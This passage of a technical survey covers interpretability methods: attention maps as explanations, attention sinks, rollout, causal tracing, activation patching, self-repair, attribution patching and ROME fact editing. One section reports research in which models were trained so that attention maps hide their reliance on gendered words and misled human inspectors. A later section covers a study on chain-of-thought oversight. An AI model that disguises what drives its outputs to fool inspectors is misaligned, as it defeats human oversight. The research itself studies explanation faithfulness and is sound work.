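The simple network did better with the original LSTM's weights than with weights it learned itself, so the original weights are not arbitrary. It did badly with the rival's weights except on anaemia, where they had stayed closer to the originals. But on both kinds of review, the rival LSTMs themselves classified about as well as the originals, with scores of 0.815 and 0.905. This is probably because an LSTM, unlike the simple network, can move information to whichever words get the most attention. The test therefore shows that ordinary attention tends to favour words that are informative on their own, but not that the rival's map misrepresents which words the rival gets its information from.

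The dispute is partly about what "explanation" means. A plausible explanation convinces people, and a faithful one matches the model's computation. Highlighting "waste" in a negative review is plausible whether or not the model relied on that word. Wiegreffe and Pinter conclude that attention can still provide plausible explanations, but that the rival models should worry anyone looking for a single faithful explanation.

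Later work suggests that alternative attention weights are easier to find in some settings than in others. *Is Sparse Attention more Interpretable?* (2021) reports that pushing attention away from a trained model's weights greatly reduced accuracy when the search started from that model's parameters, but not when a new model was trained from scratch. *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) reports that an attempt to train rival models failed for question answering and for judging whether one sentence follows from another.

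### Models trained to hide the words they use

Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations*, trained models whose own weights are misleading. They marked certain words as forbidden and added a penalty to the training objective:

$$\mathcal{R} = -\lambda \log\left(1 - \alpha^\top m\right)$$

Here $\alpha$ is the list of attention weights, and $m$ has a 1 for each forbidden word and a 0 for every other word, so $\alpha^\top m$ is the total attention on forbidden words. The constant $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty is 0 when forbidden words get no attention and $0.69\lambda$ when they get half of it, and it grows without limit as their share approaches one.

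In one task, BERT had to identify a person's gender from a biography that Pruthi and colleagues had labelled by its pronouns. With the pronouns hidden, it was right 72.8% of the time. With the pronouns visible and no penalty for attending to them, accuracy was 100%, and in the head that attended to them most, 99.7% of the classification token's attention went to the pronouns. With the penalty, that share fell below 0.001%, but accuracy was still 99.8%, which BERT could not have reached without the pronouns. Pruthi and colleagues had blocked attention between the pronouns and the other words in every layer, so the pronouns could not pass their information to those words.

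Two simpler models used different workarounds. An LSTM moved the information to neighbouring words before the attention layer. With its attention on pronouns set to exactly zero after training, it still classified over 99% of the biographies correctly. A model with no mixing before attention instead learned longer vectors for the pronouns, so a tiny weight multiplied by a long vector still affected the output, as with the tense head in the earlier example. When its attention on pronouns was exactly zero, its accuracy dropped to about 50%.

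Moving attention away from the words sometimes made the models perform worse. In English-to-German translation, moving nearly all attention away from the matching source words lowered the quality score from 24.4 to 20.6. Some of the smaller models also lost much of their accuracy at judging film reviews.

Pruthi and colleagues also showed attention maps to three graduate students, using classifiers that had learned to tell surgeons from other physicians partly by gender. With ordinary attention, the students thought gender had influenced 66% of the predictions. With manipulated attention, they thought it had influenced none, yet they rated the maps almost as trustworthy (2.67 against 3.00 out of 4). Three people is a tiny sample, but the result shows how a map can be plausible without being faithful. A low attention weight is therefore not good evidence that a model ignores a word. The result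 does not show how often ordinary training produces misleading maps, because the researchers trained the manipulated models to produce them.

### What carries over to transformers

Apart from the BERT results, the experiments that changed attention weights mostly studied a single attention layer in a recurrent network. Serrano and Smith warn that multi-head attention may behave differently, so their counts and Jain and Wallace's correlations don't transfer directly to current language models.

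The problem of mixing also occurs in transformers. Every layer after the first attends to vectors that already combine information from several positions, so a weight on the position of "nurse" is not simply a weight on the word "nurse". Pruthi and colleagues' experiments with BERT show that a transformer can rely on words that receive almost no attention in the map being inspected.

*Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) examines why language models sometimes use a word after an instruction not to. Among prompts where the model was already very likely to use the word, the average attention map looks almost the same whether or not the model follows the instruction, although one might expect failures to show less attention to "Do not" or more to the forbidden word. "Do not" received an average weight of 0.006 in both failures and successes, while the forbidden word received 0.011 in failures and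 0.012 in successes. These are averages over all heads, so a few individual heads could still differ.

### Removing whole heads

Removing a head tests the effect of its output as well as its attention pattern. Voita, Talbot and colleagues (2019), in *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*, attached a learned gate to each head in a translation model's encoder, the part that processes the source sentence, and added a penalty that pushed the gates to close. For English to Russian, they removed 38 of the 48 encoder heads and lost only 0.15 points of BLEU, a translation score out of 100. Heads with recognisable roles were removed last, which suggests that the patterns people found in attention maps often belong to heads that matter. Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019), in *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, removed many heads from already trained models, also with little loss, and reduced some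 layers to a single head.

However, if removing a head has little effect, that doesn't prove the head was idle. Kadem and Zheng (2026) point out in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* that if two heads do the same job, removing either one may have little effect, although removing both would have a large one. The result also depends on what replaces the missing output. Setting it to zero can produce activations that never occur in normal use, so some researchers substitute the head's average output. *A Capacity-Based Rationale for Multi-Head Attention* (2025) cites evidence that some heads help and others interfere, depending on the context.

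*Specialization of softmax attention heads* (2026) describes a toy task in which the model needed only about one head for each hidden feature, so researchers could remove the rest. This worked with variants of softmax that let unneeded heads reduce their output. In large language models, heads usually serve several functions, so removing one can remove several features at once.

### Attention sinks

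Many heads direct most of their attention to a token that seems unrelated to the text. Clark and colleagues found that more than half of all attention in layers 6 to 10 of BERT went to the markers that separate passages. Each text had about 128 tokens, two of them markers, so the two markers would have received 1/64 of the attention if it had been spread evenly. Vig saw a similar concentration on the first token in GPT-2 and interpreted it as "null attention". Researchers now call such positions attention sinks.

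Clark and colleagues suggest that a head attends to a marker when its function doesn't apply. In the head that links direct objects to verbs, for instance, words other than nouns mostly attend to a marker. From layer 5 onwards, small changes in the attention to markers also had very little effect on BERT's predictions. They also found evidence against another explanation, that the markers collect information about the whole passage for other heads to read. If they did, heads at a marker should attend broadly to the passage, but more than 90% of the attention there went to the markers themselves.

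Sinks are useful because softmax forces a head's weights to sum to one even when no position is relevant. *Specialization of softmax attention heads* reports that heads without a relevant token have to attend to irrelevant ones. A modified softmax, whose weights can sum to less than one, reduces this irrelevant attention. A sink can still matter indirectly, because without it the same attention would go to other positions and the head would copy more from them.

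If a head copies only a short vector from a sink, norm weighting, the correction for vector length used earlier for the tense head, also makes that sink less prominent in the attention map.

### Combining maps across layers

Other fixes try to trace information back through all the layers to the original tokens. The simplest, attention rollout, averages the attention maps of all heads in each layer, adds a term for the information that stays at its own position in the residual stream, and multiplies the results for successive layers.

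For example, suppose that in each of two layers, "of" gives half of its attention to "le" and half to itself, while "le" attends only to itself. If attention and the residual stream count equally, a quarter of the vector at "of" comes from "le" after the first layer, and three quarters from "of". The second layer again takes a quarter from "le" and three quarters from "of", but a quarter of the latter already came from "le". The total share from "le" is therefore

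$$0.25 + 0.75 \times 0.25 = 0.4375$$

A related method, attention flow, treats the attention maps as a network of pipes with limited capacities and calculates the maximum flow from each input token to the output. *In Transformer We Trust?* (Mondal and Jagtap, 2026) reports that both methods correlate better with model predictions than raw attention does.

*Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization* (Chefer, Gur and Wolf, 2020) criticises rollout for assuming that attention combines linearly from layer to layer. Rollout also ignores what heads copy and can't distinguish contributions for an answer from contributions against it. It gives the same map for every possible answer, so for a photograph of two animals, the map would be the same whichever animal was the answer.

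Their alternative, relevance propagation, starts from one chosen answer and passes a fixed total of relevance backwards through the layers, including the MLP layers. At each attention map, it computes

$$\bar A^{(b)} = I + \mathbb{E}_h\left(\nabla A^{(b)} \odot R^{(b)}\right)^+$$

where $R^{(b)}$ is the relevance that reaches the map of layer $b$, and $\nabla A^{(b)}$ is how strongly the chosen answer responds to a change in each attention weight. The method multiplies the two entry by entry, keeps only positive values and averages over heads. The identity matrix $I$ again stands for information that stays in place. As with rollout, the final step multiplies the results for all layers.

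Chefer and colleagues report that their method clearly outperforms earlier ones on image and text benchmarks. Some of these tests measure how deleting parts of an image affects the model, which provides evidence about faithfulness. Another compares the highlighted text with passages people had marked as reasons for a decision, which mainly measures plausibility.

### Attention maps as diagnostic signals

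Attention maps are still useful for finding errors, especially when a person already knows where a model should get its information. *A General Survey on Attention Mechanisms in Deep Learning* (2022) urges great care in interpreting them but notes that they can show when a model is focusing on the wrong part of its data.

*Listening makes Vision Clear for VLMs* (Chen, Tan and Shen, 2026) uses attention this way in models that process both images and text. For the query "duck neck", an existing method based on the model's answer highlighted the duck's wing. Chen and colleagues suspect that words the model has already generated distort these maps, so they use attention from the prompt's words instead. They also subtract the average map of the markers around the prompt, because those markers attend to parts of the image for reasons unrelated to the query. On a set of images with labelled parts,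 9.67% of their map's total strength fell on the correct part, compared with 8.29% for the best version of the existing method and 2.46% for rollout. An optional step removes the image background with a separate program, which would raise this kind of score even without a better attention map. The score measures agreement with the labelled part and doesn't test whether the model used that part to reach its answer.

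Eggen, Lysnæs-Larsen and Strümke (2025), in *Integrating Attention into Explanation Frameworks for Language and Vision Transformers*, accept that attention weights don't directly determine the output, but argue that they carry useful information for other explanation methods. They multiply each weight by the gradient of the chosen answer, keep the positive part and average over heads and layers. They then assign credit using Shapley values, a method from game theory that averages what each token adds to every possible group of other tokens. In their simplest version, a group's value is the sum of its tokens' scores, so each token adds the same amount to every group and its Shapley value equals its original score. The improvement over raw attention in this version therefore comes from the gradients.

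### Tokens, not features

The debate over attention is about which tokens matter, and even a perfectly faithful attention map would identify tokens rather than features. For example, Vig found a head in GPT-2 that seems to link pronouns to people. After "The doctor asked the nurse a question.", the word "She" attends strongly to "nurse", while "He" attends more to "doctor".

Even if this map is completely faithful and "nurse" determines how the model continues after "She", the map gives a single weight to everything the vector at "nurse" may represent: a stereotype about gender, an occupation, a person, the object of the verb, or the most recently mentioned person. The comparison with "He" makes some of these less likely, because a head that simply attended to the most recently mentioned person would attend to "nurse" in both cases. But that evidence comes from changing the prompt, as in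 activation patching, and the map for "She" alone could not provide it, however detailed it was.

Norm weighting, rollout, attention flow and relevance propagation give better estimates than raw attention weights of how much a token or image patch contributes, but they don't divide its contribution among features either. Eggen and colleagues' second method does address a feature, which it gets from a classifier rather than from attention. It trains the classifier on examples with and without a chosen concept, takes the direction that separates them in activation space, and measures how the model's output responds to changes along that direction at each token. Attention weights only help to combine the results across tokens.

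Since 2019, much of the research on attention has moved from reading attention maps to intervening on heads. Kadem and Zheng recommend using maps to form hypotheses and interventions to test them. They describe recent work that alters selected heads to suppress toxic text or change the subject matter of a model's output.

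## Causal tracing experiments and what they locate

A causal trace, unlike an attention map, comes from intervening on the model. Its results vary with how researchers corrupt the input and how they measure whether the output recovers.

### Three runs and a formula

Meng and colleagues use the three runs of activation patching. The first run is intact. In the second, they add random noise to the embeddings of the subject's tokens, the vectors that enter the first layer. The noise has three times the standard deviation of ordinary token embeddings. In the third, the restored run, they add the noise again but put back the activation from the intact run at one layer and one position. The model then computes everything after that point from the mix of noisy and intact activations.

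If $o$ is the correct answer, $\mathbb{P}[o]$ its probability in the intact run and $\mathbb{P}_*[o]$ its probability in the noised run, then

$$\text{total effect} = \mathbb{P}[o] - \mathbb{P}_*[o]$$

$$\text{indirect effect of } h_i^{(l)} = \mathbb{P}_{*,\ \text{clean } h_i^{(l)}}[o] - \mathbb{P}_*[o]$$

The first term of the second formula is the answer's probability when the subject is still noisy but the activation at layer $l$ and position $i$ has its original value. Meng and colleagues repeat the procedure with ten samples of noise for each prompt and average over many facts.

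In the Space Needle example, Hase and colleagues used GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters and 28 layers. Noise lowered the probability of "Seattle" from 0.923 to 0.001, so the total effect is 0.922. If a restoration raised the probability to 0.6, its indirect effect would be 0.599, or 65% of the total. Hase and colleagues report each effect as a fraction of the total, which makes facts with different starting probabilities comparable. With nine tokens and 28 layers, a full trace takes 252 restorations. Researchers plot the results as a heatmap.

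Restoring the last layer's output at "of" always brings back the original probability, because the model computes its prediction from that vector. This part of every heatmap is therefore predictable, and the informative results come from restoring earlier states.

### Two sites for a fact

Meng and colleagues traced 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers and 1.5 billion parameters. The correct answer had an average probability of 27.0% in the intact runs and 8.5% in the noised runs. Two regions of the heatmap stood out. One was in the late layers at the end of the prompt, as expected, and the other was in the middle layers at the last token of the subject, which is "le" in the Space Needle prompt.

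| What they restored | Position | Layer | Average rise in probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Residual stream, one layer | last subject token | 15 | 8.7 points |
| MLP outputs, ten layers | last subject token | around 17 | 6.6 points |
| Attention outputs, ten layers | last subject token | strongest layers | 1.6 points |
| Attention outputs, ten layers | last token of the prompt | around 32 | 8.0 points |

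Restoring a single vector at layer 15 recovered almost half of the average total effect of 18.6 points. Restoring the output of a single MLP or attention layer had very little effect, so Meng and colleagues restored the outputs of ten neighbouring layers at once.

Meng and colleagues also tested whether the MLP layers at the early site are needed. They restored the residual stream at the last subject token but held the later MLP outputs at that position at their noised values. Restoring the lowest layers then no longer had an effect, while restoring higher layers kept most of its effect. Holding the attention outputs fixed did not cause this change. An intact vector in a low layer is therefore useful mainly because middle MLP layers then process it. Meng and colleagues propose that these MLP layers take in a representation of the name and add known properties of the subject, which attention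 heads in higher layers then copy to the end of the prompt.

Individual texts vary a lot around the averages. Restoring the window of MLP layers that worked best on average brought the answer's probability to 15.0%, while restoring the best window for each text brought it to 23.6%. Choosing each window after seeing the results inflates the second figure somewhat, but some texts are clear exceptions to the average pattern. In the text about the maker of Windows Media Player, for example, the decisive token was "Windows", at the start of the name. Hase and colleagues traced 652 facts in GPT-J and found that the effect often peaked outside layers 4 to 9, for example in layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20. Only 74 of the facts had a concentrated trace, meaning that at most three other layers reached half of the peak effect. They also found that the traces do not predict which layer is best to edit.

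The same two sites appeared in two larger models, GPT-J and the 20-billion-parameter GPT-NeoX, although attention in the first layers mattered more at the last subject token than it did in GPT-2 XL.

### Noise or another prompt

One can also swap the subject for a similar one, as in the earlier Colosseum prompts, instead of adding noise. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, compared the two methods on 145 pairs of facts in GPT-2 XL. Restoring MLP layers at the last subject token gave a clear peak around layer 16 with noise, but the peak was hard to make out with swapped subjects. It was two to five times higher with noise, depending on the window size. For some arithmetic tasks in GPT-J, however, swapping gave the more concentrated trace.

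Swapping the subject and adding noise test partly different things, because only a swap preserves what the two subjects have in common. Zhang and Nanda also suspect that noise pushes the model into states that did not occur in training, where its parts no longer work as usual.

Zhang and Nanda's evidence comes from a task with a known circuit. Given "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to", GPT-2 small predicts "Mary". Earlier researchers had found "name mover" heads, which attend from the last token to the right name and copy it, and "S-inhibition" heads, which reduce the name movers' attention to the repeated name. In intact runs, the name movers gave "Mary" 0.58 of their attention. When Zhang and Nanda replaced the second "John" with "Mary", the heads behaved normally, but with the names' roles exchanged. When they added noise to the second "John" instead, the name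 movers split their attention almost evenly, with 0.26 on "Mary" and 0.21 on "John".

Restoring the output of the S-inhibition heads also worked less well after noise. It brought the model's preference for "Mary" back to only 0.49, compared with 1.04 after a swap, on a scale where 1 is the intact level. After noise, an early head that normally helps by detecting the repeated name appeared to reduce the model's preference for the right answer. Zhang and Nanda call this evidence tentative, and it comes from one task in a small model.

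The choice of tokens to change matters too. Experiments that changed the second "John" detected at most one of the three name movers, while nearly every version that changed the first "John" and "Mary" detected all three.

### Probability or logit difference

Meng and colleagues measured effects in probability. The main alternative is the logit difference, which is the score of the correct answer minus the score of a chosen wrong one. The two measures can give different results because equal changes in the logit difference produce unequal changes in probability. If only two answers are possible, logit differences of −4, −2 and 0 correspond to probabilities of 0.02, 0.12 and 0.50 for the correct answer. The first increase of 2 adds 0.10 to the probability, and the second adds 0.38.

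This affects even the main finding about position. Zhang and Nanda added up the effects of restoring MLP layers at the last subject token and divided them by the effects at the subject's middle tokens:

| Damage | Probability | Logit difference |
|---|---|---|
| Swapped subject | 4.33 | 1.22 |
| Noise | 1.74 | 0.77 |

The last subject token clearly has the largest effect when the effect is measured in probability, but the middle tokens matter more when it is measured in logit difference after noise. An experimenter could reasonably choose any of the four combinations.

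Measuring effects by probability can also miss components that work against the correct answer. GPT-2 small has two "negative" heads that lower the score of the correct name in the John and Mary task. After a swap, the correct name had an average probability of 0.03, so restoring a harmful head could lower it by 0.03 at most. Zhang and Nanda counted a head as detected if its effect was two standard deviations from the mean, which for negative effects meant below −0.027. One of the negative heads scored −0.022, so they missed it, but they found both when they used logit difference instead.

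They recommend swapped prompts and logit difference wherever possible. If both answers are names, the logit difference also cancels the effect of heads that raise the scores of all names equally.

### One layer or a window of layers

Restoring ten layers at once gives a stronger signal than restoring one, but it doesn't show what each layer contributed. To measure how much joint restoration adds, Zhang and Nanda also restored the layers one at a time and summed the effects. When they corrupted the input with noise and used probability as the metric, as in the original experiments, the joint peak was 1.40 times the summed peak for windows of three layers, 1.75 times for five and 1.59 times for ten. Restoring single layers produced only a weak peak.

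Some of this comes from the arithmetic of softmax. In the two-answer example, two layers worth 2 logits each would each add 0.10 to the probability if restored separately, but 0.48 if restored together. Softmax cannot explain all of it, because the joint peak was typically at least 20% higher across metrics, including logit difference. Zhang and Nanda suggest that restoring a window also keeps damaged information from re-entering between the restored layers, or that several layers complete a step that none can complete alone.

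Restoring a window of layers also distorts the location of the peak. Hase and colleagues explain that a ten-layer window centred on layer 1 restores only layers 1 to 5, while one centred on layer 5 restores layers 1 to 10. Peaks therefore cluster at layer 5, and many move to layer 1 when the window is smaller. In the results for GPT-2 XL, "around layer 17" refers to a range of ten layers, about a fifth of the model.

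### Components that compensate for one another

Researchers test whether a component is necessary by removing it from an intact run, but the rest of the model may change in response. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied this in a 7-billion-parameter Google DeepMind model answering factual prompts. They measured each layer's direct effect and ablation effect. The direct effect is how much the layer's own output raises the answer's score when the model converts the final residual stream into logits. The ablation effect is how much the score falls when they replace the layer's output with its output on another prompt. The ablation effect was smaller than the direct effect for most layers and prompts, although one would expect it to be at least as large because removing a layer also deprives later layers of its output.

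In one example, removing the output of attention layer 18 led attention layer 20 to raise the answer's score more than before. Late MLP layers, which normally lower the leading answer's score, lowered it less. On average, the compensation was incomplete.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found the same behaviour for single attention heads on ordinary text, in models of several families and sizes. They define

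$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{DE}$$

where $\Delta\text{logit}$ is the change in the score of the correct token after the removal, and $\Delta\text{DE}$ is the change in the head's direct effect. If a head contributes 0.5 to the score and removing it lowers the score by only 0.2, then self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. An experimenter who looked only at the drop would underestimate the head's direct contribution by more than half. The amount of self-repair varied greatly from token to token, and sometimes the correct token's score even rose after the removal.

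Possibly 30% of self-repair involves no other head or MLP layer at all. Before computing the logits, the model divides the residual stream by a factor $S$ proportional to its length. Removing a head usually makes the vector shorter, so the factor falls to a smaller value $S'$, and everything that remains counts for more:

$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{DE}$$

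Suppose the correct token has a score of 15, the head contributed 0.5, and $S/S'$ is 1.02. The change is 0.02 × 15 − 1.02 × 0.5 = −0.21, so a 2% change in scale makes up for more than half of the loss. For one head in the small model Pythia-160M, Rushing and Nanda looked at the tokens where the head contributed most. The factor fell on 91% of these tokens when they replaced the head's output with its output on other text, and on all of them when they replaced it with zeros.

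Negative heads account for another part. In GPT-2 small, *Copy Suppression* (2023) attributes 39% of the self-repair that follows the removal of the three name movers to the two negative heads described above. These heads lower the score of a name that earlier heads have already promoted. Without the name movers, "Mary" is promoted less, so the negative heads suppress it less and its score partly recovers.

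Causal tracing restores activations instead of removing them, but the same heads probably affect it in reverse. When a researcher restores a head that promotes "Mary", the negative heads resume suppressing that name, so the measured effect is smaller than the head's own contribution.

### A faster approximation and its errors

Activation patching needs a separate run for every activation tested. Nanda, in *Attribution Patching*, proposes estimating all the effects at once from the gradient of the metric $M$, such as the logit difference:

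$$\hat\Delta = \nabla_a M \cdot (a_{\text{clean}} - a_{\text{corrupted}})$$

The gradient measures how strongly the metric responds to a tiny change in each entry of the activation $a$ in the damaged run. Multiplying it by the actual change gives the estimated effect. This takes two forward passes through the model and one backward pass, however many activations there are. Nanda estimates that the method reduces computation by a factor of about 30,000 for every head at every position of a 100-token prompt in GPT-2 XL. He recommends it for generating hypotheses to check with real patches, and finds that it works decently for the outputs of single heads but badly for the whole residual stream.

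The estimate goes wrong when the response isn't linear. The model in the earlier example multiplies the strengths of "tower" and "in Seattle" and halves the product. In the damaged run both strengths are 0, so changing either one slightly has no effect, and the gradient is zero. Attribution patching therefore estimates the effect as 0, although restoring the strengths to 2 and 3 raises the score by 3.

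Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, correct the estimate with the next term of the Taylor series:

$$\hat\Delta_{\text{corrected}} = \nabla_a M \cdot \delta + \tfrac12\,\delta^\top H\,\delta$$

Here $\delta$ is the change in the activation and the matrix $H$ contains the second derivatives of the metric. In the example, $H$ has zeros on its diagonal and ½ elsewhere, so the added term is ½ × (2 × ½ × 2 × 3) = 3, and the corrected estimate is exact. In a real model, $H$ would be far too large to write out, but the formula requires only the product $H\delta$, which can be computed with one additional backward pass. For large changes, the correction can be split into several smaller steps.

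Zhang and Wang took the five heads or other components with the largest true effects on each prompt and expressed the average error as a percentage of the range of true effects. Some of their results for 14 combinations of model and task are:

| Model and task | Attribution patching | Corrected in one step | Corrected in five steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, John and Mary task | 18.1% | 12.0% | 3.0% |
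| Llama-3.1-8B, John and Mary task | 19.8% | 8.4% | 3.5% |
| Pythia-410M, John and Mary task | 22.3% | 47.5% | 18.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, facts | 53.2% | 50.5% | 48.7% |
| Gemma-2-9B, facts | 60.8% | 57.0% | 56.9% |

On Pythia-410M, the activations changed so much that a single step overshot and doubled the error. The fast estimate was least accurate, and the correction helped least, on factual recall, the task for which Meng and colleagues developed causal tracing.

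Errors of this size can cause a circuit analysis to miss a component. A head in GPT-2 that detects repeated names ranked 7th by true effect but 27th by attribution patching, which underestimated its effect by a factor of 4.4. The correction moved it up to 12th. Zhang and Wang also found that most of the error arises in the layers after the patched component, so the component's own nonlinearity is a poor guide to which estimates to distrust. They instead compare the size of the correction term with the estimate itself. Flagging components where this ratio exceeded 0.3 caught 89% of the seriously wrong estimates in Pythia-410M, but only 36% of the flagged estimates were seriously wrong.

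In *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (2026), Zhang, Wang and Minxing Zheng observe that a few components account for most of attribution patching's error, and that each component's error is similar across prompts of the same task. They therefore patch a few components exactly and use the measured errors to adjust the remaining estimates.

### Mixture-of-experts and diffusion models

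Many recent models replace each MLP layer with a set of smaller networks, called experts, and send each token through only a few of them. In *Expert-Aware Causal Tracing of Factual Recall in Sparse MoE Language Models*, Lu, Modarressi and colleagues (2026) asked whether a successful restoration of such a layer can be attributed to one expert. They added noise to the subject, restored the layer's output at the last token of the prompt, and measured the change in logit difference. They used 128 facts to choose layers and experts and another 128 to test them.

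In Qwen3-30B, which uses 8 of 128 experts per token, restoring layer 44 raised the logit difference by 0.901. Restoring only expert 69's contribution raised it by 0.463, which is 51% of the full layer's effect and 0.400 more than the average for other active experts. The contribution was specific to the fact, since inserting the same expert's contribution from a different fact changed the result by −0.032. But the restoration never made the correct answer the model's top prediction.

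Mixtral-8x7B uses 2 of its 8 experts. Restoring its layer 19 raised the logit difference by 0.457, but the expert that Lu and colleagues had selected contributed only 0.099, less than other active experts did. Only the pair of experts that the model had used stood out, exceeding randomly chosen pairs by 0.303. Two layers that both pass the usual test can therefore be organised quite differently inside. Even the result for Qwen3 doesn't identify a feature, because an expert is a whole network with a many-dimensional output. Lu and colleagues restored only the last position, so their experiment doesn't show whether these models have the early site at the subject.

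In *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, Park and Jo (2026) looked for both sites in masked diffusion models. Unlike GPT, these models start with an entirely blank answer and fill it in over several steps, and each token can draw on the text before and after it. Park and Jo traced two such models, LLaDA and Dream, and two ordinary models of similar size. They measured what percentage of the lost probability each restoration recovered.

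All four models had an early site in the MLP layers at the last subject token and a late site, dominated by attention, at the position where they give the answer. LLaDA is stronger evidence than Dream because it was trained from scratch, whereas Dream started from the weights of one of the ordinary models and could be expected to agree with it. In GPT models, the last token of the name is the first to represent the whole name. In LLaDA, every token of the name can draw on all the others, so that can't fully explain why the last one matters.

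The peaks in the diffusion models were weaker and more spread out, even when Park and Jo compared only facts the models had given similar probabilities. Peaks can therefore appear at the same location on the heatmap but differ in how concentrated they are.

### Seven tests for the influence of a hint

Causal tracing works well for facts about a named subject, because the experimenter knows which tokens to damage and what the answer should be. Other behaviours have been harder to locate. In *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) added a misleading hint to multiple-choice questions, such as a statement that a Stanford professor believes the answer is C. On 48 questions, a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model from DeepSeek answered correctly without the hint and chose the suggested wrong answer with it.

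Li and colleagues put activations from the run without the hint into the run with it, and measured

$$R = \frac{m_{\text{patched}} - m_{\text{hinted}}}{m_{\text{clean}} - m_{\text{hinted}}}$$

where $m$ is the logit of the correct answer minus that of the suggested one. If $m$ is 4 without the hint, −2 with it and 1 after the patch, then $R$ is 3/6, so the patch has undone half of the hint's effect. They compared the average $R$ for questions where the hint had changed the answer with the average for similar questions where it had not. A site responsible for the model's giving in to the hint should score higher in the first group.

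Li and colleagues ran seven such tests, varying where they patched and how they chose the sites. Only a scan of six layers and the last 24 token positions, on 33 changed questions and 33 controls, gave a positive difference. A search over 144 sites is likely to turn up something by chance, so they checked the result in two ways. They patched the best sites together, and they chose sites on some of the questions and tested them on others. Both checks gave negative differences.

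The hint affects the model, so something inside the model must carry that influence, but it may be spread over many places or the tests may have missed it. Li and colleagues note that they limited $R$ to values between 0 and 1 and that its denominator varied between questions, so the negative differences don't show that the mechanism is weaker when the hint succeeds. The scores also describe the next token's logits, not the final answer the model would have written.

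The two sites that Meng and colleagues found are less likely to be due to chance, because they averaged each cell of the heatmap over 1,000 facts and the peaks lay well outside the margins of error. Testing the chosen site on new examples matters much more for a trace of a single prompt or a search over a few dozen prompts.

### Where the information is and how the model uses it

If restoring an activation brings back "Seattle", that activation and the information left in the rest of the damaged run are together enough to recover the answer for this prompt and this kind of damage. As in the earlier tower example, the result doesn't show which part of the vector restored the answer.

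Nor does it show how the model arrived at the answer. Nanda illustrates this with the John and Mary task. He changes the second "John" to "Mary" and restores the residual stream one layer and one position at a time. In the early layers, the right answer returns only when he restores the position of the changed name. Around layers 7 and 8, this shifts to the last token, so heads in those layers must move information from one position to the other.

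The attention heads that move information from the second "John" to the end of the prompt could be moving either of two things. The model might detect at the second "John" that the name has occurred before, and send that result to the end. Or it might send the name "John" itself and, at the end, copy whichever earlier name is different. Both would produce the same shift at the same layers, so the patching results alone can't distinguish them, even though the vector that moves would represent a different feature in each case. Further experiments on GPT-2 small support the first account.

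## What a located site tells you: editing it and taking it apart

If the middle MLP layers store the Space Needle's location, researchers should be able to edit the location there and find out how those layers produce it. They have tried both. Edits worked in many places, including layers where causal tracing shows little effect, and analysing the middle layers has so far explained only part of what they do.

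### Writing a new fact into one layer

Meng and colleagues followed their traces with an editing method called ROME (Rank-One Model Editing). It changes a single matrix $W$, the second matrix of one MLP layer, which maps the neuron activations to the layer's output. ROME treats the neuron activations at the last token of a name as a key, $k_*$, and the layer's output as the value stored under it. To move the Space Needle to Rome, it searches for an output $v_*$ that leads the model to answer "Rome", then changes $W$ so that $k_*$ produces $v_*$. Benz, Stöpler and colleagues (2026), in *KnowledgeDebugger*, give the update as

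$$\hat W = W + (v_* - W k_*)\,\frac{(C^{-1}k_*)^\top}{(C^{-1}k_*)^\top k_*}$$

The matrix $C$ records how active the neurons are, alone and together, across ordinary text. Multiplying $\hat W$ by $k_*$ gives exactly $v_*$. The outputs for other keys also change, but less if those keys have little in common with $k_*$.

For example, suppose two neurons have $k_* = (1, 1)$ and the first is much more active in ordinary text, so that $C$ has 4 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Then $C^{-1}k_* = (0.25,\ 1)$ and the denominator is 1.25. A text that activates only the first neuron, with strength 1, gets 0.25/1.25 = 20% of the change, and a text that activates only the second, with the same strength, gets 80%. The edit works mainly through the neuron that is less active in ordinary text, which limits the edit's effect on other texts.

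ROME evaluates $v_*$ by the answer it produces and by its side effects on other text, so a successful edit doesn't show which features in $v_*$ produce "Rome".

### Does the trace predict where an edit works?

ROME edits layer 6 of GPT-J by default, a choice based on traces averaged over many facts. Hase and colleagues asked whether the trace of an individual fact predicts how well an edit to that fact works. They took the 652 GPT-J facts described earlier and edited each one at nine layers. One edit made the model complete "Autonomous University of Madrid, which is located in" with "Sweden" instead of "Spain".

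They scored each edit by how much of the possible increase in the new answer's probability it achieved. If "Sweden" rises from 0.02 to 0.90, the score is 0.88/0.98, or about 0.90. At layer 6, the correlation between this score and the tracing effect was −0.13, and at most layers it was close to zero. They also calculated $R^2$, the share of the variation in scores that a predictor accounts for:

| Predictor of edit success | $R^2$ |
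|---|---|
| Choice of layer | 0.947 |
| Tracing effect | 0.016 |
| Both | 0.948 |

ROME's average score was 99% at layer 6 and above 96% at every other layer tested except the last, where it was lower. Most of the variation is therefore probably between the last layer and the rest, so there is little for the trace to predict. But the high scores also count against the idea that an edit has to be made where the fact is stored. Hase and colleagues got similar results with GPT-2 XL, a second dataset, rephrased prompts, and facts whose traces were concentrated in a few layers.

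They then changed the editing task to make it more like causal tracing. For the Madrid example, the four new tasks were:

| Task | Subject in the prompt | Aim of the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Tracing Reversal | intact | raise the answer the model gives when the subject is noised |
| Fact Erasure | intact | lower "Spain" |
| Fact Amplification | intact | raise "Spain" |
| Fact Forcing | noised | raise "Spain" |

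They tried four editing methods on each task: ROME, MEMIT (a related method that spreads the change over several layers), and ordinary training restricted to either one layer or five. On average, the choice of layer now explained only 58.5% of the variation, which left more to predict, but adding the tracing effect explained at most another 3.2%.

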